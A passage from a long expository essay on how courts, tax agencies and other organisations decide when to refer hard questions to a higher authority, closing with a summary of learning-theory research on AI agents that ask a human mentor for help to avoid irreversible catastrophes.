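If the second court disagrees with the first, the Supreme Court is as unsure as it was before either ruled. One more ruling would make it 70% confident in one rule or the other and cut the expected loss from 50 to 30, so it should wait if *k* + *c* is less than 20. If the first disagreement comes from the fourth court, one more ruling can't change the Court's choice, because even another ruling for B would leave A ahead. Only three more rulings for B in a row would reverse it, and the chance of that is about 8%. Unless *k* + *c* is close to zero, the Court should end the conflict at once.

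A conflict among lower courts is therefore a reason for the higher court to wait if it arises early, but a reason to rule if it arises late. The model also implies that waiting is most valuable when lower courts are moderately reliable, because one ruling is enough if they never err, and even many rulings are useless if they do no better than chance. A more harmful mistake justifies waiting longer, contrary to the common instinct to send important questions up first.

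Judges also have preferences, so in a second version of the model some courts lean towards A and others towards B. The Supreme Court learns more from a ruling that goes against the lower court's known leaning. If a court that usually favours the police rules for a suspect, the justices have more reason to think the suspect's argument is strong.

Clark and Kastellec tested the timing prediction on 336 questions that divided the appeals courts and that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. The Court took the question immediately in 46% of cases when the conflict appeared with the second ruling, and in 71% when it appeared with the seventh. On average, 4.5 lower courts had ruled before the Court stepped in.

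The pattern fits the model but does not prove that the justices were learning. The data leave out conflicts that the Court never resolved. Few conflicts began as late as the seventh ruling, and by then few of the country's thirteen appeals courts were left to hear from, so the Court may have had less to wait for. The assumption that lower courts rule independently is also doubtful, because judges read each other's opinions. If the second and third courts merely copied the first, three rulings for A would give the Court little more information than one.

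People live under different rules while the justices wait. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, appeals courts disagreed about how to review sentences, so defendants with similar cases faced different standards depending on where they committed their crimes. The model includes this harm in *c*, but it falls on the defendants rather than the Court, so the justices may wait too long.

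### Technical advice in the US tax service

An examiner at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, can ask the national office for a technical advice memorandum on an unusual case. Lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel write these memoranda, which the agency uses to resolve hard issues in particular cases and to treat taxpayers consistently. A taxpayer who believes that tax offices handle an issue inconsistently, or that the issue is unusually complex, may also ask the examiner to refer it.

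The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) sets out how a local office refers a question to the national office. The local office drafts a statement of the facts and issues, and the taxpayer has ten days to object. The two sides then have another ten days to agree on a single version. If they cannot, both versions go to the national office with a memorandum on the main differences. The lawyer who receives the request should discuss it with the local office within 21 days. If the answer is likely to go against the taxpayer, the taxpayer can first argue the point at a conference.

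The taxpayer can correct the facts, and the national office can reframe the issues after consulting the local office. Unlike the Prussian law commission, the national office therefore does not depend on one official's description of the problem.

The national office also considers whether the problem affects many taxpayers. If it does, the office may publish general guidance instead of a memorandum or alongside one. A memorandum settles only one taxpayer's case, and the IRS warns that nobody may cite it as precedent, so another examiner who meets the same problem may have to ask again.

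Technical advice is slow. The IRS has a senior official follow up on requests that are more than 180 days old. Examiners and their lawyers can get informal advice much faster, and the IRS instructs its lawyers to acknowledge telephone calls and emails within one business day. Technical advice memoranda, once common, have become rare.

The best figures on this shift are for a related document, the formal advice the Chief Counsel's lawyers give to managers of IRS programs. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office within the IRS, found that the lawyers issued 68 such memoranda after Congress passed a tax law in 1998, more than twice as many as in 1997. For 2018, the first year after a much larger tax reform, they had released only 12 by the following February, and only one of those was about the reform. Budget cuts explain part of the fall. But there were surely no fewer new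 questions, so many answers probably went out by telephone or email. That is quicker for the official who asks, but it leaves colleagues and taxpayers with no written answer to consult.

### Requests for instructions in China

Chinese judges often ask a higher court how to decide a pending case, a practice called *qingshi* (requesting instructions). The request may be a written report or a telephone call, and the parties may never learn of it.

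The best-known formal request came from Shandong province. In 1990 Chen Xiaoqi used Qi Yuling's name and examination results to take Qi's place at a vocational school. Qi discovered this years later and sued. The provincial high court was unsure how the law protected Qi's right to education, so it asked the Supreme People's Court. That court replied in 2001 that Chen had infringed a right guaranteed by the constitution and was liable for damages. It published the reply as a judicial interpretation that other courts could apply, but withdrew it in 2008.

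Most requests are more modest and have more to do with the judge's own position. Chinese courts have long disciplined judges for "wrongly decided cases" and counted reversals against them. The legal scholar Carl Minzner argued in 2009 that these penalties push judges to consult the higher court before they rule, since that court is unlikely to reverse a ruling that follows its own advice. Judges also ask because statutes are vague or because they want to share responsibility for a politically sensitive case.

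The main criticism of qingshi is that it makes the later appeal meaningless. Chinese litigants normally get one appeal, to the court directly above. If that court has already told the trial judge what to decide, the loser is appealing to judges who made up their minds without hearing the parties, based on whatever the trial judge chose to tell them.

The Supreme People's Court has tried to replace private advice with open transfer of cases. In 2010 it told lower courts they could ask the court above to take over certain cases, including difficult cases, cases of a new type, and cases that raised a legal question of general significance. If the higher court takes the case, it hears the parties itself, and the loser can appeal to the next level. More detailed guidance issued in 2023 treats a new type of case as suitable for transfer if it is also difficult and complex, and includes questions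 on which courts in the area have recently reached seriously conflicting results.

Transferring a case preserves the appeal, but the higher court must then hold a whole trial, when answering a telephone call would take ten minutes. Other reforms therefore address the judge's reasons for calling. Rules issued in 2015 made judges responsible for their cases for life, which could have made them more timid, but also provided that a reasonable difference over the meaning of a law should not count as a wrongly decided case. In 2023 the Supreme People's Court opened an internal website where judges can ask experts questions of law, though the answers are only advisory. There seems to be no reliable national count of informal requests, so it is hard to know whether these changes have reduced them.

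### The systems compared

| System | Trigger | Who may trigger it | Does the case wait? | Does the answer bind others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reference | Doubtful question of EU law that matters to the case | The national judge | Yes | Yes, across the EU |
| Certified question | Unsettled state law that could decide the case | Usually a federal court; the state court may decline | Usually | Generally, as precedent on that state's law |
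| Interlocutory appeal | Controlling question, real room for disagreement, likely saving of time | The trial judge, then a party, with the appeals court's consent | Only if a court orders it | Usually, within the region |
| US Supreme Court review | Conflict between courts, or an important question | A losing party, with four justices' consent | No, unless a court orders it | Yes, across the country |
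| US tax technical advice | Unclear, unusual or inconsistently treated tax issue | The tax office, sometimes at the taxpayer's request | Usually, on that issue | No |
| Qingshi | Difficulty, sensitivity or fear of reversal | The judge or the lower court | Usually | Only if the Supreme People's Court publishes it as an interpretation |

A referral is least useful when the case has to wait for an answer that binds nobody else. An informal qingshi answer has both drawbacks and is usually given without the parties' comments. An EU reference also pauses the case, but its answer can save later courts from asking the same question, so the delay is easier to justify when the question will recur.

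### Asking too often and asking too seldom

Some EU references were plainly unnecessary. In 2025 the Court of Justice closed 12% of its preliminary ruling cases, roughly 67 references, under two articles of its procedural rules. One covers requests that are clearly inadmissible or outside the Court's powers. The other covers questions that the Court has already answered, or whose answer is clear from earlier judgments or beyond reasonable doubt. Some of these references may still have raised good questions in a defective form.

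The share of cases in which an advocate general writes an opinion is a less direct sign of how many raise new questions, because the Court of Justice may do without an opinion if a case raises no new point of law. In 2025, 31% of the cases it closed had an opinion, down from 39% in 2024. Gaudissart attributes the fall mainly to a lack of new points of law. The figure covers appeals as well as references, and applying an old principle to new facts can still be hard. Even so, it suggests that many questions reach the Court because a national judge was uncertain or had a duty to ask, and not because existing law gave no answer.

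Several courts may also refer the same question at the same time. Italian judges sent the Court of Justice 110 references in 2025, half of them in February, largely because many migrants were challenging removal orders that depended on the meaning of "safe country of origin" in EU law. Each judge may have had a good reason to refer, but the Court needed far fewer requests to settle the point.

Failures to refer are harder to find, since a court that wrongly decides a question itself leaves no request to count. The clearest European example is *Commission v France* (2018). France's Council of State had decided a dispute about tax on dividends without referring the question of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice found that the Council had misread EU law and that the right reading had not been obvious. This was the first time it had held a country in breach of EU law because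 the country's top court failed to refer a question.

Litigants have a few other ways to challenge a court's failure to refer. Lacchi's *Review by Constitutional Courts of the Obligation of National Courts* describes how constitutional courts in several member states check whether last-instance courts met their duty to refer questions to the EU Court. sud.ua's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court* reports that the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, faulted a German federal court for refusing a detailed request for a referral without giving reasons. But these remedies only help litigants who know that a question existed and can afford to keep litigating. A ruling that a court gave no reasons also doesn't show that it should have referred the question.

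Some judges may deliberately avoid review by a higher court. *Gaming Certiorari* argues that American judges who dislike being reversed can "bury" a difficult issue, for instance by making a case harder for the Supreme Court to review. The paper's game-theoretic model shows that judges could gain from doing this, but not how many do. Chinese judges who dislike reversal have the opposite incentive, because they can ask a higher court privately and then rely on the answer. Fear of reversal can therefore lead to too many questions or too few, depending on whether asking protects the judge.

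The rate of needless references is known, but the rate at which courts fail to refer questions they should have referred is not, so the two can't be compared. French courts sent only 17 references to the Court of Justice in 2025, one of France's lowest totals in twenty years. That could mean French judges had few doubts, or that they resolved too many alone.

Requiring courts to explain why they did not refer a question, as *Remling* does, makes missed references easier to detect and takes little extra time. The Dutch chamber decided about 2,350 cases a year with its standard formula. If explaining why no reference was necessary took fifteen extra minutes per case, the total would be under 600 hours a year, spread over the whole chamber. Referring even a tenth of those cases would send about 235 questions a year to Luxembourg, more than a third of the number that all EU countries sent in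 2025, and would suspend each of those lawsuits for well over a year.

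## Does settling new cases make later ones rarer?

The number of questions that national courts referred to the EU's judges reached a five-year high in 2025, even though each answer should spare later courts from asking the same question. Referrals become rarer only if answers accumulate faster than new questions arise, and the people who answer them have limited time.

### How many people can one expert help?

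The economist Luis Garicano analysed this limit in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In the model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to an expert, who passes the hardest ones to someone more specialised. Learning to solve unusual problems takes time, so it is worthwhile only for a person who sees the unusual problems of many workers.

Suppose each park gatekeeper meets one problem a day and passes up a share *q* of them, and an expert at the parks department needs *h* days to deal with each. A group of *n* gatekeepers takes up *n* × *q* × *h* of the expert's day. The expert is fully busy when this equals one, so the largest group the expert can support is:

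*n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × *q*)

If *h* is 0.2, the expert can answer five problems a day.

| Share of problems passed up | Gatekeepers per expert |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 |

An order to refer anything new pushes *q* towards 100%. A smaller rise can also create a backlog. Suppose a department has 100 gatekeepers and one expert, who can answer five problems a day. If *q* rises from 5% to 10%, the gatekeepers send ten problems a day, and after 250 working days 1,250 are waiting.

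In Garicano's model, workers learn less and ask more when communication is easier, and ask less when knowledge is easier to acquire. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen found this pattern among American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Software that gave people better information was associated with more autonomy, and internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less. A parks department that sets up a hotline should therefore expect more questions, and one that gives its gatekeepers a searchable file of past answers should expect fewer.

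In their review *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg conclude that early empirical work supports many of the main implications of the theory, which they helped build. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard use the earnings of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises output by at least 30%. They got this figure by fitting the model to the data, so it measures the benefit only if the model is right.

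An experiment at a Colombian government agency gives more direct evidence. Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, studied the effects of training randomly chosen frontline employees. The study covered 655 employees, 526 of them on the front line, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. Trained workers produced more and asked their managers for help less often, which gave the managers more time for strategic work. About 45% of the programme's benefits came through the managers. *Worker Skills and Organizational Spillovers*, an earlier version, adds that senior trained workers began to help untrained juniors, which further reduced the demand on managers.

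The Colombian agency was teaching answers that somebody already knew. Garicano's model has the same limitation, because it assumes a known, unchanging mix of problems. It also leaves out learning from the expert's answers, so *q* never falls by itself. To find out whether referrals gradually disappear, we need a model in which answers accumulate.

### Precedents that lose their value

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, compare precedents to machinery that a company must replace as it becomes obsolete. Let *L* be the stock of useful precedents, *I* the number that courts add each year, and δ the share of the stock that loses its value each year. Then:

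*L* next year = *I* + (1 − δ) × *L* this year

In the model, the world changes at a steady pace, so the same share of precedents, δ, becomes obsolete every year. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, for instance, is less useful once people drive cars. The stock of useful precedents, *L*, stops growing when the number added each year, *I*, only replaces those that become obsolete, which happens at *L* = *I* ÷ δ. Courts that add 100 precedents a year end up with about 2,400 useful ones if δ is 4.2%, but only about 300 if δ is 33.1%.

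When a legislature passes a new statute, nobody can be sure how judges will read it, so more disputes go to court instead of settling. Those lawsuits produce precedents, which make the results of later disputes easier to predict, so litigation falls. But it never stops, because changing conditions create new kinds of dispute and make some old precedents obsolete.

Landes and Posner estimated δ from 658 federal appeal decisions of 1974 and 1975. They counted how often judges cited decisions of each age, divided by the number of opinions that courts had written in each earlier year, and measured how fast the ratio fell with age. These are some of their estimates for precedents set by courts below the Supreme Court, with the time a precedent takes to lose half its value:

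| Field | Value lost per year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 4.2% | 16.5 years |
| Tax | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Labor law | 11.8% | 6 years |
| Civil rights | 33.1% | 2 years |

The civil rights figure comes from only 43 cases, during a period when Congress and the courts were remaking the field, so it may not reflect a lasting rate. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a precedent's usefulness. If a precedent is so clear that nobody sues over the question again, judges stop citing it and it looks obsolete. Landes and Posner acknowledge this but think such precedents are rare.

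Supreme Court precedents lost value more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons. Landes and Posner attribute this to the breadth of those precedents, since the Court takes few cases and tends to choose important ones. A broad principle of liability should stay useful longer than a ruling that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings. But Landes and Posner did not measure breadth directly, and judges may keep citing the Supreme Court simply because they must obey it.

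They also did not test the prediction that matters most here, that litigation falls as precedents accumulate. By their figures, the federal appeals courts were still producing more precedents every year. This doesn't refute the theory, because the population, the economy and the number of statutes were also growing. But the courts still had no shortage of new questions after forty years of rapidly accumulating precedent.

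### When does a court stop investigating?

Baker and Mezzetti (2012), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, model how a court chooses between studying an unsettled case closely and following the nearest precedent. They assume that a single fixed line correctly separates permitted from forbidden conduct and that the mix of cases stays the same. Investigating a case takes resources *C* and reveals the right answer, while a wrong decision causes a loss *L*.

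Suppose whether a vehicle belongs in the park depends only on its noise, on a scale from 0 to 100, and vehicles of every noise level arrive equally often. The department has admitted a vehicle at 20 and refused one at 80, so the right limit is somewhere between them, and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A gatekeeper who admits a vehicle at 32 without asking therefore has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a call to the department costs $20 and a mistake costs $100, a gatekeeper who thinks only about today's case should call when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. This applies to vehicles between 32 and 68, which are 36% of arrivals.

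Suppose the department then admits a vehicle at 50. The gap shrinks to 50–80, and the gatekeeper needs to call only about vehicles between 56 and 74, or 18% of arrivals. If the department next refuses one at 65, the share falls to 9%. In this fixed world, settling new cases makes later ones rarer.

A gatekeeper who also thinks about the future should call more often, because each answer helps with later vehicles. But even this gatekeeper should always rely on precedent for the cases closest to it, because the chance of a mistake there is tiny and a call costs $20.

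The result depends on the cost of investigating. In the middle of the gap a guess is wrong half the time, so its expected cost is half of *L*. If *C* is below that, the court keeps learning until it knows the dividing line. If *C* is higher, the court eventually stops while some of its answers are still wrong. Baker and Mezzetti calculate the gap at which it stops, where β is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one:

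gap = 4(1 − β)(2*C* − *L*) ÷ (β*L*)

With *C* = 60, *L* = 100 and β = 0.9, the court stops once the gap is below about 9% of the whole range. A fall in referrals can therefore mean either that people have found the right answers or that asking is too burdensome, and a supervisor who counts only referrals can't tell which.

Learning also produces inconsistent decisions. On the first day, the gatekeeper would refuse a vehicle at 68.5 without calling. If the department then admitted one at 66, the gatekeeper would admit everything up to about 69, including an identical vehicle at 68.5. Baker and Mezzetti think a sensible court should accept some inconsistency, because refusing to change course would preserve mistakes. According to the published abstract, they also find that inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

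They suggest that the model also applies outside courts, for instance to an employee deciding which grievances to refer to a superior. But the right answer may change over the years such an employee works. If the park's noise limit can move by one point a year in either direction, a gap of 15 points grows to 17 within a year unless the department issues new rulings.

### What one ruling reveals about other cases

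In Baker and Mezzetti's model, one ruling can settle many cases. If the department admits a vehicle at 50, every quieter vehicle must be acceptable too. Real law has more exceptions. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, assume that the right answers stay fixed over time but vary irregularly from one set of facts to the next. They model this as Brownian motion, a path that wanders up and down at random around a steady trend.

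A lower court in their model judges a case between two precedents by drawing a straight line between the two known results. Its uncertainty, measured by the variance, is:

σ² × (distance to left precedent) × (distance to right precedent) ÷ (distance between precedents)

Here σ² measures how irregular the law is. With σ² = 1 and precedents at 0 and 10, the variance is 0.9 for a case at 1 and peaks at 2.5 for a case at 5. If the higher court rules on the case at 5, the maximum on either side falls to 1.25. Each further ruling reduces the uncertainty about nearby cases, but no finite number of rulings removes all of it.

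A case outside the range of existing precedents has a precedent on only one side, so the variance is σ² times the distance from the nearest precedent. It is 5 for a case at 15 and 20 for a case at 30, and it grows without limit as the distance increases. A new ruling between 0 and 10 does not reduce it.

New cases can therefore fall between old ones or outside their range. If they fall between old ones, the need for rulings declines. But suppose new technology extends the range by five units every year, and the court wants to keep the variance at or below 2.5. It must then rule on a new case every 2.5 units, or twice a year, for as long as the technology keeps advancing. The rate of referrals stays constant, even though the old answers are all still correct.

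Callander and Clark also find that the best case for the higher court to hear is almost never the most novel one or the closest call. Suppose police use a powerful new device to see inside a home. The search may be far from any precedent, and judges may not know exactly how intrusive it is, but they can be almost certain that it is too intrusive. A ruling would remove much uncertainty without changing many decisions. The higher court does more good by choosing a case whose answer could correct mistakes in similar cases. It would also help a gatekeeper to ask whether calling the department is likely to change what happens at the gate.

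### Do organisations run out of rules to write?

In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou traced how Stanford University's written rules changed over many decades. They treated each new rule, revision or repeal as a response to a problem or pressure, such as a new government regulation. If rules settle problems for good, a university that already has more rules should need fewer new ones.

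Schulz (1998) found in the records of a large American research university that it produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. This contradicts the common belief that bureaucratic rules lead to more rules.

Schulz's explanation is less reassuring than the result. As rules multiply, staff handle more situations by routine, so the organisation recognises fewer situations as new and learns less. A decline in new rules could mean that the old ones work well, or that officials are forcing unfamiliar problems into familiar categories, as Lipsky's overworked officials did, and we can't tell which from the count of new rules alone.

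An organisation can also deal with new problems by changing old rules. Jennings, Schulz and colleagues, in *Weber and legal rule evolution*, studied how a single law developed and found that most of its expansion came from revisions to existing sections, which a count of new sections would miss. Court interpretations, changes in political parties and shocks such as war drove the growth. So the evidence supports a fall in the number of new rules, but this doesn't necessarily mean that new problems become rarer.

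### Lawsuits that left the question open

In all these models, a dispute that reaches the decision-maker can produce an answer that later cases can use. But American courts can resolve many lawsuits against police officers and other officials without producing such an answer. This is because, under qualified immunity, an official who violates someone's constitutional rights pays no damages unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful.

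From 2001 the Supreme Court required judges to decide first whether the official had violated the Constitution, and then whether the law had been clear. The first victim of a new kind of misconduct might still lose, but the ruling would help the next one. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Court made the first step optional. It accepted that the two steps helped the law develop, but thought judges were using scarce time on hard questions that did not affect the outcome. In that case, Utah police had entered a home without a warrant after an informant bought drugs there. The Court held that the officers were immune because no clearly established law forbade the entry, and did not decide whether the entry was lawful.

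*The New Qualified Immunity* (2015), by Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, examines how appeals courts used this freedom. It covers 844 decisions from 2009 to 2012, involving about 1,460 claims. Judges left the constitutional question open in roughly a quarter of the claims. Only a few per cent of the claims led to a ruling that an official had violated a right that was not yet clearly established. Such a ruling gives later victims a new precedent to rely on.

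A question that judges leave open can stay open permanently. The first plaintiff loses because no earlier case is close enough, and the judge sets no precedent, so the next plaintiff loses for the same reason. If judges settle a recurring question in three suits out of four, it takes 1.3 suits on average to get an answer, compared with ten if they settle it in one suit out of ten.

The Supreme Court's argument for *Pearson* is reasonable when the facts are so unusual that an answer would help nobody else, or when the lawyers have argued the question badly. A hurried answer may also mislead later judges. But the argument is weak when the case concerns a practice that police use every week. Judges could save time by skipping the question in unusual cases and still answer it in common ones, but *Pearson* lets each court skip it in either.

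### Appeals that kept coming back

The US Department of Veterans Affairs decides claims for disability benefits in regional offices. A veteran who disagrees can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to a separate federal court. The Board can grant the claim, deny it, or remand it (send it back for more work). In the 2016 financial year the Board decided about 52,000 appeals. It remanded about 46%, granted some benefit in 32% and denied 18%.

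If every remanded appeal came back to the Board and had the same 46% chance of being remanded again, the average appeal would need 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, Board decisions. Veterans' advocates called the system a hamster wheel. A typical remand asked for missing records or a better medical examination. By the time the file returned, the veteran's health might have changed or new evidence might have been submitted, so the delay could make the earlier work obsolete and the Board could need another examination.

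These decisions did little to prevent later appeals. The Board publishes its decisions online, but under its regulations they set no precedent, so a regional office that loses one appeal can make the same mistake in the next case. The court above the Board resolves most cases either by a single judge's ruling, which also sets no precedent, or by approving a remand that both sides requested. Many of the errors also concerned one person's medical history, which no general ruling could have settled.

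The Board did have a programme for catching errors early, which Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus evaluated in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers checked a random 5% of the judges' draft decisions and sent the judge a memorandum about any legal error they found, so that the judge could correct it before issuing the decision. The random selection allowed a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases. Using records of almost 600,000 cases, the researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board.

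They concluded from internal records that the programme had two conflicting purposes: finding many mistakes so that the Board could turn the common ones into instructions for everyone, and reporting an accuracy rate. The reported rate stayed above 90% while the court was sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Reviewers who looked harder for errors would have lowered the rate, so the programme rewarded the Board for finding few.

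### What an answer needs in order to last

An expert who answers five questions a day can answer 1,250 in a 250-day working year. If the same new problem appears at 100 gates and the expert tells each gatekeeper separately, 13 such problems will take up the whole year. If the department publishes each answer and requires all the gatekeepers to follow it, the expert answers each problem only once. Informal tax advice and Chinese *qingshi* replies usually lack this advantage.

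The answer must also be general enough to reuse. A ruling to "admit any scooter limited to walking speed" may settle thousands of cases, instead of the one settled by "admit this red scooter". The main argument for a narrow ruling is that a broad one is riskier when the expert has seen only one scooter. The department can start with narrow answers and replace them with a broader one after seeing several different cases. Baker and Mezzetti's model supports this order, because the court in it relies on precedent for a growing share of the unsettled cases as it nears the end of its learning.

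Finally, somebody has to revise the answers as circumstances change. An expert who spends all year replacing outdated answers, at 1,250 a year, can keep about 30,000 current if answers lose 4.2% of their value a year (1,250 ÷ 0.042), but only about 3,800 if they lose 33.1%. If the gatekeepers need more answers than the expert can keep current, publishing every answer will not stop the backlog from growing.

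An outdated answer can also do more harm than a missing one, because a gatekeeper who finds no rule may call the department, but one who finds an old rule will probably follow it. A department could put an expiry date on each answer, or ask gatekeepers to report when following it led to a bad result. Either method creates extra referrals, so the department has to leave the expert time to handle them.

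## Can an AI system ask for less and less help and stay safe?

One expert can supervise many AI agents only if each agent asks fewer questions as it learns. But an agent that asks less must not start causing serious harm, and even tiny risks add up over time. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through each step without a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of getting through 10,000 steps, a week's work at one decision a minute, is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through a century at that pace, it would need a risk per step of about 1 in 5 billion.

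Most learning theory does not address this problem, because it usually lets the learner try every action and requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is a good result. That error rate is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a surgical robot.

### A learner that never guesses

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied a learner that must not give wrong answers but may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times. After each "I don't know", it learns the right answer.

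One of their examples is a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too, but the owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, so an owner who learns about each group separately may need 1,024 answers. But there are only 90 ways to pick a troublemaker and a peacemaker. The owner can list all 90 pairs, predict when every pair still on the list implies the same result, and ask when the pairs imply different results. Each answer removes at least one pair, so the owner never needs to ask more than 89 questions.

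This is close to the test for a free case in Horty's model, where the gatekeeper asks for help only when the record leaves both outcomes open. The free cases run out here because the owner starts with a finite list of rules that is sure to include the right one.

However, a learner that never guesses can need a very large number of questions. If the unknown rule requires some of *n* yes-or-no conditions to hold, a learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that never guesses can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. A practical agent will therefore have to make some mistakes, and it needs a way to limit the harm they do.

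### Measuring the risk of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that works for *T* steps. At step *t* it observes an input *x*ₜ that describes the situation. It then either chooses an action *y*ₜ or asks a mentor, who shows it π(*x*ₜ), the action the mentor's policy prescribes. The payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before.

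Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

*R* = ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

If the mentor would have had a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.03. As *T* grows, a good agent's expected regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help must both approach zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

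Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### The assumption behind precedent

An agent can ask less only if an answer about one situation tells it something about others. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. For any two situations *x* and *x*′:

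|μₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left side compares the action the mentor would take in situation *x* with the action the mentor would take in *x*′, when both are taken in *x*. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*. So if the situations are similar, the mentor's action from *x*′ is nearly as safe in *x* as the mentor's own choice there.

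Suppose an agent in a hospital uses a patient's weight to choose between a low and a high dose of a drug, with a doctor as its mentor. Too little of the drug fails to stop the disease, and too much is poisonous. Weight is scaled so that the lightest patient is 0 and the heaviest is 1, and *L* is 1. If the doctor chose a dose for a patient whose scaled weight differs from the current patient's by 0.01, repeating that dose lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

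Judges make a similar assumption when they follow a precedent, and they too have trouble deciding which similarities count. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone will wrongly treat the two spots as similar. The agent must be able to measure correctly how far a new situation is from past cases, but it does not need to know *L* or the full description of each situation.

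Local generalization also assumes that a wrong decision in a close case does little harm, which is often false in law. In Baker and Mezzetti's model of courts, a mistake does the same harm however close the case is to the line. Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption limiting the harm from mistakes is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action caused a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which they show is impossible even for simple policies.

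### Why it is impossible in general

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which an agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means that in some settings the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The result holds even if the inputs arrive at random and the agent knows *L* and all the inputs in advance.

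The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a separate coin toss determines which. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the next. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can switch between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization.

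Suppose the hospital's patients span a weight range of 100 kilograms and the right dose can switch every 10 grams, which makes 10,000 sections. The agent treats a million patients and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses for about 900,000 patients and is wrong for about 450,000. With *L* = 1, a wrong dose carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.000025, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 wrong doses is about e^(−450,000 × 0.000025) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

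The proof would fail with too few sections, because the agent could ask about each one. It would also fail with as many sections as steps, because each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would keep a fair chance of survival. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

No real drug behaves like this, but the theorem shows that an AI system that is cautious and good at judging similarity still needs to know how complicated its mentor's policy can be.

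### When questions can become rare

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity and that the class satisfies one of two conditions.

One condition uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations where every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class. For example, suppose the class contains every policy that gives the low dose below some cut-off weight and the high dose above it. A single patient can get either dose, depending on the cut-off. But no cut-off gives a lighter patient the high dose and a heavier one the low dose, so the VC dimension is 1.

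With a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be smoothed, meaning that an adversary may choose the odds of the next situation but not the situation itself. The adversary also may not make any group of situations more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under an even spread. If σ is 0.1, the next patient can have at most a 10% chance of coming from any given 1% of the weight range.

The other condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers. If the dimension is finite, the inputs need not be smoothed. It is infinite for the cut-off policies, because the adversary can always present a patient who falls in the middle of the remaining gap and declare the learner's guess wrong.

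Under either condition, the following algorithm works for a choice between two actions, and an extension handles more:

1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives every policy the same weight.
2. At each step it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, however ordinary the situation looks. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
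3. If it has not asked, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that policy proposes.
4. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If even that one is too far away, it asks, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

In step 4 the agent looks for a precedent for the action it is about to take. For example, a hundred similar patients who received the low dose do not justify giving the high one.

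The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Let *n* be the number of features that describe a situation, *d* the VC or Littlestone dimension, and *D* the greatest distance between any two inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the expected regret is at most:

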